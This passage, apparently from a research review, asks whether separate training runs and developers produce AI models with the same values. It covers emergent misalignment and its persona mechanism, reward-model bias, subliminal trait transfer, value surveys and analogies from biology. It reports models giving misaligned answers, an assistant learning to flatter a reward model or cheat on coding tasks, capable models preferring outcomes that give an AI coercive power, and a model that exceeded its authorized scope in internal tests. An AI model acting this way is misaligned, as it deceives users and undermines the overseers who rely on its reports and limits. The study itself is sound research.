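This is good evidence against the claim that models recover quickly and permanently. It is weaker evidence against emergent misalignment itself, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. They tested one base model with 50 answers to each of eight questions and did not study variation between seeds. But the result means anyone comparing two post-training runs has to match the data closely, including the length of the answers, before attributing a difference to chance or to the base model.

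### Whether misaligned versions share a mechanism

If differently trained versions of a model misbehave for the same internal reason, a developer might be able to detect or prevent the problem in all of them. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) compared three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they found the direction in its internal activity that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones, and ranked 368 attention heads by how much each moved the activity in that direction.

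Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. If each top five had been chosen at random, the chance of any head appearing in all three would have been about one in a thousand. Haseeb and Tahir also replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output. This reduced misaligned answers from 50.7 to 12.5 percent for finance and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent for sports. For medicine, they fell only from 38.9 to 22.9 percent, so other parts of the network must have mattered more there. Each of these rates comes from only nine questions.

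Nadaf looked for the mechanism in the original 14-billion-parameter assistant, before any harmful training. The model processed the same answers twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the same speaker was described as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected how the speaker was described. Answers on four unrelated subjects gave similar sets of directions in that activity, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

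Removing those directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the directions to the original assistant, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. Versions fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports had also shifted in nearly the same direction. These results suggest that harmful fine-tuning strengthens a character the model could already represent.

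The removal may have done more than that, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. It might have lost the ability to represent any reckless speaker. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, and editing them out of the weights didn't work. Rao and colleagues found no internal signal that consistently accompanied misalignment. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to an abrupt turn in the direction of the weight changes, but in their experiment the turn didn't coincide with the change in behaviour.

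Haseeb and Tahir's versions all started from one model, as did Nadaf's, so they inherited the same heads and directions. The shared mechanism could therefore be a feature of that pretraining run. To test whether separate pretraining runs converge on it, researchers would need to give the same harmful fine-tuning to several base models that differ only in seed, then line up the models' internal coordinates before comparing them.

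### Reward models

Assistants also acquire values through the reward model, a second language model that many developers use to score answers during reinforcement learning. Developers train it on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Its scores rank possible answers from best to worst, so they amount to a set of learned values that is easier to read than an assistant's.

For *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), researchers had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as a reply to a question, then used tools from the psychology of language to identify the values expressed by the high- and low-scoring words. These values differed systematically between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and amount of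 preference data.

The researchers traced the reward models' biases to the base models. If Llama gives a word a probability of 0.02 as a reply and Gemma gives it 0.01, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.69, which can serve as a score for how much more likely Llama is to reply with that word. Scores calculated this way showed the same biases as the finished reward models. Training on preference data had not erased the values inherited from the base models, even though the data were supposed to supply the reward models' values.

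Llama and Gemma come from different companies, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining seed. Eisenstein and colleagues isolated it in 2023 and found that reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more under distribution shift than those that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. This fits the finding that the pretraining seed affected gender bias in the copies of BERT.

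Such disagreements matter because reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well. Suppose two reward models agree on ordinary answers, giving a clear one 10 points and a vague one 5. Neither was trained on long, flattering answers, and by chance one gives them 3 points and the other 14. An assistant trained with the second would eventually try a flattering answer, get the highest score for it, and learn to flatter.

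### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire a preference from another model's output, even when the output has no visible connection to the preference. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes their experiments. A "teacher" model that preferred a particular animal generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers filtered out any reference to the animal. A "student" model trained on the remaining sequences came to prefer the same animal. The transfer failed when the teacher and student had been initialized independently.

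The two-weight network from the discussion of theory shows why a common starting point helps. Let its answer to the input (1, 0) represent its liking for owls, and let (1, 1) represent the number task. A teacher starts with weights of (0.5, 0.5). Fine-tuning on owls moves them to (0.7, 0.5), which also raises its answer on the number task from 1.0 to 1.2. When a student with the same starting weights learns to copy that answer, both its weights rise equally, to (0.6, 0.6). Its liking for owls therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.6, although it has never trained on owls.

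If a student starts at (0.8, 0.6) instead, its answer on the number task is 1.4. Copying the teacher lowers its weights to (0.7, 0.5), and its preference for owls falls. A student that starts at (0.2, 0.8) would move to (0.3, 0.9), and its preference for owls would rise. So a student with a different starting point may still move in the teacher's direction, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Tang and colleagues measured how much of the starting point two models need to share. They used versions of Pythia-160M that differed in initialization, data order or both, and tried many training settings for each pair. They trained some of these models themselves because they found that a released set meant to vary only the initialization had not varied it. They counted a student as having acquired the preference if it was more likely to name the animal than every control student was.

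| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer can occur without a shared initialization, but in these models it was usually far weaker. The pattern was less clear in the OLMo family, where the median gain was 9.6 points for identical models, 2.1 for pairs that shared only an initialization, and 3.4 for pairs that shared only a pretraining corpus. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

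*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the effect did not transfer between an OLMo and a Qwen model in either direction. For example, the Qwen model named dogs in 10.1 percent of its answers before training on numbers from an OLMo model that favored dogs, and in 5.2 percent afterward. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Tang and colleagues' result, since they searched many settings for any student that beat its controls and could detect much smaller effects.

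A second method transferred preferences more easily. The student wrote continuations of ordinary text and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. However, the targets can include probabilities for animal names, so the signal is less hidden than in a list of numbers. In related tests where the student learned only from the teacher's most likely words, removing animal names from the targets sharply reduced the transfer.

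Subliminal learning complicates the comparison of separate runs. Models that share a starting point may respond the same way to undetected signals in the data. If developers train on text from each other's models, their assistants could also come to share preferences that none would have developed independently. This is one possible reason for similarities between commercial models. But Tang and colleagues have so far tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in very small models.

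### Long reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments on biases and emergent misalignment trained models to imitate a fixed set of answers. The models had 3 to 32 billion parameters, and their original weights were usually frozen. Today's assistants are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model's own outputs affect what it learns from next. Longer training of this kind could erase the differences between base models or add new ones.

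A standard version of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how both could happen. It maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the model's starting behaviour. If π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y and r(y) is its reward, the best possible result gives each answer a probability proportional to:

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose two base models can each answer a question bluntly or tactfully. The first gives the blunt answer 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, and the reward model scores the tactful answer one point higher. With β = 1, training lowers these rates to about 60 and 8 percent, so the models still behave very differently. With β = 0.1, both rates fall below 0.02 percent, and the models behave almost identically.

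If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the formula leaves the rates at 80 and 20 percent however small β is. Strong reinforcement learning would therefore make the models agree where one answer clearly scores higher, and leave their inherited differences elsewhere. In real training, though, a model could drift towards whichever answer it happened to sample early when the scores are equal, like the agent with two equally good actions. And if each developer built a reward model on its own base model, strong training could push two assistants towards different answers because the rewards would differ.

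The formula assumes that training finds the best possible result, which is doubtful when a model has to discover long sequences of actions. In one run, an assistant might learn to cheat on programming tasks because it happened to find a way in the first week, while in another run it never does. A fine-tuning experiment with fixed examples can't show how often this happens, because every run sees the same examples. A released assistant comes from one base model, one set of rewards and one history of sampled answers, so outsiders who test it can't tell which of the three produced a given trait.

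## Whether models from different developers hold similar values

Outsiders can't repeat a company's training, but they can question the assistants that many companies have released. If assistants from competing developers had the same values, despite different code, staff and random choices, that would suggest large models tend towards those values. Several surveys have found close agreement. How much this agreement tells us about separate training runs depends on what the surveys measured and how independently the developers worked.

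### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues compared 23 models, 18 open-weight (anyone can download them) and five proprietary. They asked the models about their preferences among 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They generally asked each question ten times and used the share of answers that favoured an outcome as the probability that the model preferred it.

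They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a method from psychology that turns inconsistent choices into a scale. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose the fitted means are 1.2 for a fall in global poverty, 0.4 for receiving a kayak and −0.6 for a US government shutdown, and every variance is 0.5. The square root is then 1. The model should choose the fall in poverty over the kayak with probability Φ(0.8), or 79 percent, and the kayak over the shutdown with probability Φ(1.0), or 84 percent. The fitted values also predict that it will choose the fall in poverty over the shutdown 96 percent of the time, even if it was never asked to compare those two.

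Researchers can test the fitted utilities on comparisons they left out of the fitting. These predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Those models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1 percent.

Mazeika and colleagues compared pairs of models by computing the cosine similarity between their lists of utilities. Models with higher scores on the knowledge test MMLU had more similar utilities, even when they came from different model families. The researchers call this utility convergence and suggest that overlapping pretraining data are a driving factor. They compare it to the convergence of representations that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis describes.

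Their experiment couldn't separate that explanation from others, because all the models they tested were chat models that had been through post-training. They also found that post-training can change these preferences quickly. After they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. If developers post-train their assistants towards similar conduct, that could also make the assistants' utilities converge.

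Some of the trend may come from weak models answering less consistently. Random error lowers a correlation according to a standard formula:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ · r₂)

Each r is a model's reliability, the correlation between two separate measurements of the same model. If the true correlation between any two models' preferences is 0.9 and two weak models each have a reliability of 0.5, their measured correlation is 0.45. For two strong models with reliabilities of 0.95, it is 0.86. The measured correlation nearly doubles, although the strong models' preferences are no more alike than the weak models'.

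How much models agree also depends on which outcomes they are asked to compare. Almost any model that understands the question should prefer less poverty to an asteroid impact, so comparisons like this may mostly measure comprehension. Political questions are a better test because informed people disagree about them. On 150 proposals for US policy, most of the models had very similar preferences. The method can detect disagreement. When a Llama model imitated politicians, its preferences as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its preferences as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its preferences as Donald Trump.

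The models still differed in some ways that matter for safety. More capable models generally disliked outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, but a few capable ones liked them. An average similarity over 500 outcomes could easily hide such differences.

### Wording and answer order

Mahajan and colleagues found that models often decline to choose when allowed to, so it is unclear how much the answers they give when forced to choose depend on how the question is asked.

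Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the fitted utilities depended on how questions were presented. They translated the questions into six languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options, and placed questions after long passages about software problems. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. But the checks covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so they don't establish that models from other developers are equally stable.

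Answer order had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns either habit into a 50–50 preference. Averaging also made the models' other choices easier to predict, and the researchers argue from this that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. However, averaging would also help if the models were just biased towards one letter, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right.

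They also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a Boston museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. The utilities therefore reflect more than the A-or-B format, though they don't explain many of the free choices.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) cites another measurement of this kind, a values dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika and several co-authors work. According to the paper, the dashboard shows that models rank outcomes nearly identically in forced choices. Such close agreement could come largely from easy comparisons.

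### Ten models and 3,000 dilemmas

Dilemmas from everyday life might seem to leave more room for disagreement, but Huang and colleagues found even less of it there. They had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each write ten possible actions for every one of their 3,000 scenarios. Each action expressed one of the ten basic values in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as benevolence, security, tradition or power. They arranged the actions into 15,000 questions with four options each, put these to ten models from American and Chinese companies, and counted how often each model chose each value. (They gave one slow and expensive model, Grok-4, a tenth of the questions.)

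This gave every model a list of ten frequencies. The correlation between any two models' lists was 0.99 or 1.00.

That sounds like near-perfect agreement, but two models can have the same frequencies and still give different advice. Suppose every question offers the same four values, and two models choose them 55, 25, 15 and 5 percent of the time. If their choices on individual questions are otherwise unrelated, the chance that they pick the same option is:

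0.55² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.39

They would disagree on 61 percent of the questions, but their lists would correlate at almost exactly 1 over 15,000 questions. The models' real agreement may well be much higher than 39 percent, but the correlation can't show that. The share of questions on which two models chose the same action, corrected for chance, would be a better measure. Huang and colleagues published their raw results, so anyone could calculate it.

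Models could also choose values at similar frequencies because some options are better advice than others. In one scenario, a separated parent is upset that the other parent plans to take their three-year-old to a new partner's house without discussing it first. The options are to insist on being consulted, propose a meeting about their earlier agreement, focus on the child's enjoyment, or remind the other parent of family traditions. Many advisers would suggest the meeting, whatever their own values. If actions written to express power or tradition are often worse advice, all competent models will choose them less often.

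The human results fit this explanation. The average frequencies of 47 participants correlated at 0.99 with the models' average, so the shared pattern isn't unique to AI. It could reflect good advice or what models learned from human writing, including Reddit, where the scenarios came from.

Individual participants differed far more than the models did, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of this spread is probably sampling error. Each person answered about 107 questions, so each value appeared as an option only about 43 times, compared with 6,000 for most models. For a value that someone chooses a quarter of the time, the standard error is about 6.6 percentage points with 43 appearances and 0.6 points with 6,000. Participants also gave the same answer only 69.4 percent of the time when a question was repeated. Scoring each model on 107 questions would make the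 comparison fairer.

On the questionnaire, Gemini-2.5-Pro's declared values had an average correlation of 0.70 with those of the other models, while every pair of the others correlated above 0.85. In the dilemmas, however, its choices followed the same pattern as theirs. The models' declared values were only weakly related to their choices, so a survey based on the questionnaire alone would have identified Gemini as different even though its advice barely differed from the others'.

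*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of 5,728 Reddit dilemmas, each presented with two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. The researchers sorted the values behind the options into four broad groups. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash all favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. About 92.5 percent of the models' choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

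This supports the claim that models from different developers favor similar values, although GPT-4o was both one of the models tested and the model that identified the value behind each option. It also shows how much the description of models' values depends on the categories used. Models rated benevolence among their highest values in Huang and colleagues' questionnaire, but those in Chen and colleagues' study tended to choose growth over it.

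### The Artificial Hivemind

Advice questions limit models to a few options, so researchers have also compared what models write when they can answer freely. In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", in which each model repeats itself and different models give similar answers. They asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

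The similarity scores compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Answers to different prompts typically had a cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, while answers to the same prompt often scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to make them more varied.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too easy to beat. Two answers about time are more alike than an answer about time and one about oxygen simply because they share a topic and vocabulary. They therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs by having a language model label the ideas and, separately, by grouping the embeddings.

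| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labelled by a language model) | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs (Jiang and colleagues) | 61.2% |

Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from the models answering the same question. But the last figure is still two to three times the stricter baselines, so the shared question doesn't explain all of the similarity.

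The re-analysis also found one dominant metaphor for time and many rare ones instead of two clusters, but no greater diversity. Of 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 models, 90.2 percent compared time to a river, 4.5 percent to a thief and 3.3 percent to weaving.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the evidence for the Hivemind lacks a human comparison, because people, too, have compared time to a river since antiquity. They tried to collect human responses in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They don't claim to have disproved the Hivemind.

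### One word at a time

Parikh's census asked for single-word answers and counted exact matches, which avoided the need for embeddings. He gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers about trees, and "hammer" made up 95 percent of those about tools. When asked only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

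A preference for common words does not alone explain this. If models had chosen among the observed answers in proportion to how often each appears in ordinary text, the most popular answer in a category would have averaged 12 percent of responses, but it averaged 63 percent. Models that avoided the most popular answer also tended to choose the same alternative. For example, "mustard" made up 91 percent of the condiments other than ketchup. In 18 of the 20 categories with human data, models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

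The format affected some answers. Picasso was the most common painter when a one-word reply was required, but van Gogh was the most common in free replies. Agreement was also much weaker on virtues, the category closest to values, where the most popular answer, honesty, made up only 23 percent of the total. Naming a virtue is a poor test of having it, but the weaker agreement is a reason not to infer that models share values because they name the same trees.

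### Where the shared answers come from

A study of metaphors gives some support to Mazeika and colleagues' guess about pretraining. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested three base models. When Llama 3.1 continued a sentence introducing a metaphor about time, it compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers added a cheerful offer of help at the start, as an assistant might, 87 percent of its answers compared time to a river.

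The table shows each base model's favourite comparison with that assistant-style opening.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River (87%) | Thief (85%) | Thief (76%) |
| Doubt | Shadow (51%) | Shadow (30%) | Shadow (37%) |
| Language | Bridge (21%) | Bridge (56%) | Bridge (43%) |
| Nostalgia | Time machine (30%) | Blanket (31%) | Ghost (16%) |
| Hope | Light (33%) | Candle (29%) | Lighthouse (34%) |

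All three models had the same favourites for doubt and language, but not for time or nostalgia. A model can therefore repeat itself heavily without matching the others. The researchers had only one pretraining run of each model, so they could not tell whether the differences came from the training text or from chance.

Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on a small set of example answers to try to change its favourite comparisons. One example using the model's existing favourite raised that comparison to between 48 and 92 percent of answers, depending on the topic. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, and a river remained the favourite. They conclude that fine-tuning amplifies existing preferences but doesn't introduce new ones.

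Their own results limit that conclusion. The model learned an implausible time metaphor from just five to seven repetitions in a dataset of about 1,000 examples. Developers use far more examples than that to teach an assistant how to behave, so the experiment gives little reason to think that this training can only strengthen values already in the base model.

Later training can also bring two assistants closer together. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 model series after each stage of post-training. The embedding distance between their answers was 0.252 after training on example answers. It fell to 0.172 after training on preferences between answers, and to 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The two series have different base models, but both come from the Allen Institute for AI, so similar post-training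 data could account for some of the change.

### More like themselves, but not more like one another

In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues studied five families of open-weight models, with one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The models answered each of 279 open-ended prompts at least 30 times. The researchers compared the answers on 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style.

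Over time, answers from the same model became more alike, while answers from different models became less alike on many measures. The distance between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 measures and decreased on 17 of them. The distance between different models changed significantly on 21 measures and increased on 14 of them.

The distance between models rose by 9.6 percent when the researchers matched answers sentence by sentence, but fell by 10 percent when they used embeddings alone. The sentence-level measure correlated better with people's judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing (0.61, compared with 0.42 for embeddings), though these judgements covered only 90 pairs.

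In a separate comparison of 18 models, they put the distances on a common scale:

similarity = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

The random distance comes from pairs of answers drawn from any models and prompts. A score of 1 means two models' answers differ no more than two answers from one model do. For embeddings, the score was (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or 0.91. For a measure of shared wording, it was only 0.34, so the models expressed similar content in different words.

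The biggest changes between 2024 and 2026 were in features such as how models ended their answers, where the distance between models rose by 169 percent. Two assistants could differ in this kind of house style and still give the same moral advice, so the growing distance is evidence against a general trend towards identical output, but not evidence that the models' values are diverging. Most of the models were small, so the leading commercial systems may have changed differently.

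Parikh found no general trend across developers either, after accounting for differences between large and small versions of the models. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to the common answers, while the Claude 5 generation moved away from them.

### What a survey can say about a training run

Companies normally release only one training run of each recipe, so comparing released models can't separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of chance. If one assistant scores 60 for honesty and a competitor scores 70, the difference might come from their training data, or chance might produce a gap that large between two runs of the same recipe.

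Agreement is somewhat more informative than disagreement. If assistants from many developers had honesty scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, that spread would include differences between recipes, chance differences between runs, and measurement error. If these are independent, their variances add up, so chance alone should produce a standard deviation of no more than about 3 points in a typical recipe. Close agreement between developers' models would therefore put a rough upper limit on how much the random seed matters for whatever the survey measured.

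But that argument requires developers to work independently, and they don't. They train on much of the same web text, and Fortier and colleagues note that organizations also generate training data with existing models. If several companies train on answers from one popular assistant, their assistants may agree partly because they all copied chance results of that assistant's training run, perhaps through subliminal learning.

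Developers also want many of the same things, such as an assistant that is polite, helps with ordinary work and refuses to help with serious crimes. If two assistants refuse to explain how to make a bomb, that is evidence that both companies trained them to refuse. It is only weak evidence about which values training would produce without that effort.

Other differences are deliberate. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public and describe how each company wants its models to behave. If one company wants its assistant to stay neutral on a moral question and another allows its assistant to give an opinion, the assistants may answer differently because both were trained as intended.

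Comparing models from one developer removes some of these problems but not all. In Parikh's census, Claude Fable 5 named gouda when asked for a cheese and mango when asked for a fruit in all eight attempts. Its answers were clearly further from the common ones than those of Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the same generation. Parikh couldn't explain the difference. The two models might differ in size, data, post-training and seed, and any of these could be the cause.

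Differences between successive models can be much more serious. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. A developer therefore can't assume a new model will be as well aligned as the last one. But the two models' training recipes presumably differed, so the case doesn't show what changing only the random seed would have done.

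It also shows how released models can seem more alike than trained models as a whole. Developers test their models before release and hold some back, so the public mainly sees those that passed. If 10 percent of training runs produced an assistant that ignored its limits and developers held back every one, a survey of released assistants would find none.

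## How training differs from biological and human development

Two animals with the same genes usually develop the same organs in the same places, despite many small accidents along the way. Biologists have spent more than a century working out why this happens and where it fails. Their explanations help show what would have to be true of training for separate runs to produce the same values. Human development is also a useful comparison because it is the best-studied process that produces values.

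### Canalization and equifinality

In 1942, the British biologist Conrad Waddington observed that wild animals of one species look much more alike than most mutants do, even though their genes and surroundings vary. He explained this by canalization, the tendency of development to reach the same end state despite disturbances in genes or environment. He pictured a developing cell as a marble rolling down a hillside of ridges and valleys, where each valley leads to a stable cell type. As *Canalization and Control in Automata Networks* explains, a disturbance has a significant effect only if it forces the marble over a ridge into another valley. *Mechanisms of gap gene expression canalization in the Drosophila blastoderm* reports canalization at the molecular level in the system that lays out the body segments of fruit fly embryos.

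Waddington's hillside resembles the loss landscape, but its valley walls always push the marble back towards the middle. In the two-weight network, training corrects any error in the sum of the weights but not changes in their difference, because the loss is flat in that direction. A trait is canalized only if something corrects deviations in that trait.

A related idea is equifinality, which means reaching the same end state from different starting points. In 1891, the embryologist Hans Driesch shook apart the two cells of a newly divided sea urchin egg, and each grew into a small but complete larva instead of half of one. Weight decay made every run of the two-weight network reach the same weights, but those weights gave wrong answers on some new inputs, so equifinality doesn't guarantee a good result.

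Biologists also distinguish between kinds of disturbance. Pélabon et al. (2010) list three, each of which has a rough counterpart in training:

| Disturbance | Name for resistance to it | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| Different genes | Genetic canalization | A changed recipe, such as a new architecture |
| Different surroundings | Environmental canalization | Different training data |
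| Chance events during development | Developmental stability | A different random seed |

A process could resist one of these and not the others. Developmental stability matters most for repeated runs of a single recipe, but much of the theoretical work concerns mutations.

### How buffering can evolve without a target

Biologists had usually assumed that canalization evolves because natural selection removes individuals that deviate from one best form. Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington’s canalization revisited*, tested whether canalization could evolve without a best form.

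Each individual in their simulation is a network of ten genes that switch one another on and off. A gene's activity s runs from −1 (off) to 1 (on), and wᵢⱼ is the effect of gene j on gene i. At each step of development, every gene's activity changes to:

sᵢ(t+1) = f( Σ wᵢⱼ · sⱼ(t) )

The function f turns almost any positive total into 1 and almost any negative total into −1. Development ends when the activities stop changing, and the final pattern is the individual's form. Individuals whose activities haven't settled after 100 steps do not survive.

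A two-gene example illustrates buffering. Suppose the first gene starts on (+1) and the second starts off (−1), and each gene affects itself with a strength of 1 and the other with a strength of 0.5. The first gene's total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it stays on, and the second gene's total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it stays off. If a mutation raises the second gene's effect on the first to 0.8, the first gene's total falls to 0.2 and both genes keep their states, so the network is buffered against that mutation. If the mutation instead raises the effect to 1.5, the first gene's total falls to −0.5 and it switches off permanently.

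Siegal and Bergman started with 500 copies of one randomly generated individual and let them mate at random for 400 generations, with occasional mutations. When they removed all selection for a particular form, the individuals' networks still became much less sensitive to mutation. This also happened when they additionally removed the advantage of couples whose offspring survived more often, so that the only remaining requirement was for development to reach some stable state.

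Siegal and Bergman ran 100 simulations at each of three network densities, in which genes had on average 75, 40 or 14.4 percent of the possible connections. The densest networks weren't especially robust to mutation at the start, but they ended up the least sensitive to it. In these networks, the share of mutations that still allowed development to settle rose from 73 to 95 percent.

Without selection for a best form, however, the populations drifted far from their starting form. Two populations could each become very good at reproducing their own form while the forms grew further apart. Similarly, two developers could each have a training recipe that gives consistent values from run to run, but those values could differ between the two recipes.

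The simulation is a limited guide to training. Every individual in a simulation started development from the same pattern of gene activity, so the experiment didn't test equifinality or developmental stability. It also shows only that canalization can evolve without a best form. *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* notes that natural selection easily explains resistance to environmental disturbance, but resistance to mutation is harder to explain.

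### Identical genes, different animals

Buffering can hide differences as well as prevent them. Siegal and Bergman cite an experiment in which Rutherford and Lindquist impaired the protein Hsp90 in fruit flies. Hsp90 helps other proteins keep working under stress, and impairing it revealed a large amount of genetic variation that had previously had no visible effect. Similarly, models from different training runs can behave alike on familiar inputs but differently on unfamiliar ones.

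Animals with the same genes and surroundings can also turn out differently. Biologists call the cause developmental noise, meaning chance events during growth, such as which of two branches of a nerve cell reaches its target first. In 2020, Linneweber and colleagues found that among fruit flies with almost identical genes, the wiring of certain visual neurons was more lopsided in some flies than in others. Flies with more lopsided wiring walked straighter towards a visual landmark.

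Experience can then widen such differences. In 2013, Freund and colleagues described 40 genetically identical mice that lived together for three months in one large enclosure with plenty to explore. The mice came to differ in how widely they roamed, and those that roamed more grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. A mouse that happens to explore a little more finds more to explore, much as the agent with two equally good actions kept choosing the one it had tried first.

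Development therefore controls the body plan much more tightly than it controls fine neural wiring and individual behaviour. A fly's walking style is closer to a value than its number of legs is, although it isn't a value itself.

### Shard theory and its critics

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how people acquire values. According to the theory, people inherit fairly simple reward circuitry and develop their values from it through experience. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022) gives the example of a friend's smile activating a person's reward centre. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations involving friendship.

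Pope and Turner assume that the fine detail of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out mostly random. They argue that genes can't directly make people value or fear a learned concept such as death, because the concept doesn't form in the same neurons in everyone. If they are right, two people with identical reward circuitry could acquire quite different values from different experiences. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same account to AI models trained by reinforcement learning.

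The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that this comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He cited studies in which genetic differences accounted for part of the variation in political, religious and moral values, while the family home accounted for little. He also pointed out that genes influence many traits more with age, with estimates for intelligence rising from about 20 percent of the variation in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood. Miller argued that this influence should shrink if genes only set up a simple reward system before birth and experience did the rest.

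Pope replied that shard theory doesn't predict how heritable values are. He guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. The theory is about how genes have that effect, for example through reward circuitry that differs between people.

Another AI researcher, Steven Byrnes, explained in the same discussion why genetic influence could grow with age. A child might have inborn rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but never hear such ideas in a sheltered childhood. As an adult she probably will hear them, and then they appeal to her. Byrnes also thought genes can't specify everything a person likes. He likes a certain chocolate, a certain river and thousands of other things, and nobody has a gene for each of them. People have roughly 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between brain cells.

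Both sides accept that genes affect values. They disagree about whether people inherit detailed dispositions or mainly a set of rewards that shapes what they learn, and the heritability figures fit either account. Applied to separate training runs, Byrnes's explanation suggests that a constant reward can gradually outweigh the accidents of early experience. But a reward can do this only where it favours one outcome over another. The agents that learned to find a yellow line had the same reward in every run, yet they came to prefer different colours because the reward never distinguished between those colours.

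### How alike people's values are

Identical twins raised together are the closest human equivalent of two training runs that use the same recipe. They have almost the same genes and share a home, but their experiences aren't exactly the same.

Twin studies compare them with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If r₁ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest version of the method estimates:

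genetic share = 2 · (r₁ − r₂)

shared home = r₁ − genetic share

everything else = 1 − r₁

Suppose identical twins' scores on a political questionnaire correlate at 0.42 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.22. Genetic differences then account for 40 percent of the variation, the shared home for 2 percent and everything else for 58 percent. These figures are invented but close to typical findings. Miller cites a review that puts the heritability of political values at about 40 percent, and a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 49 percent.

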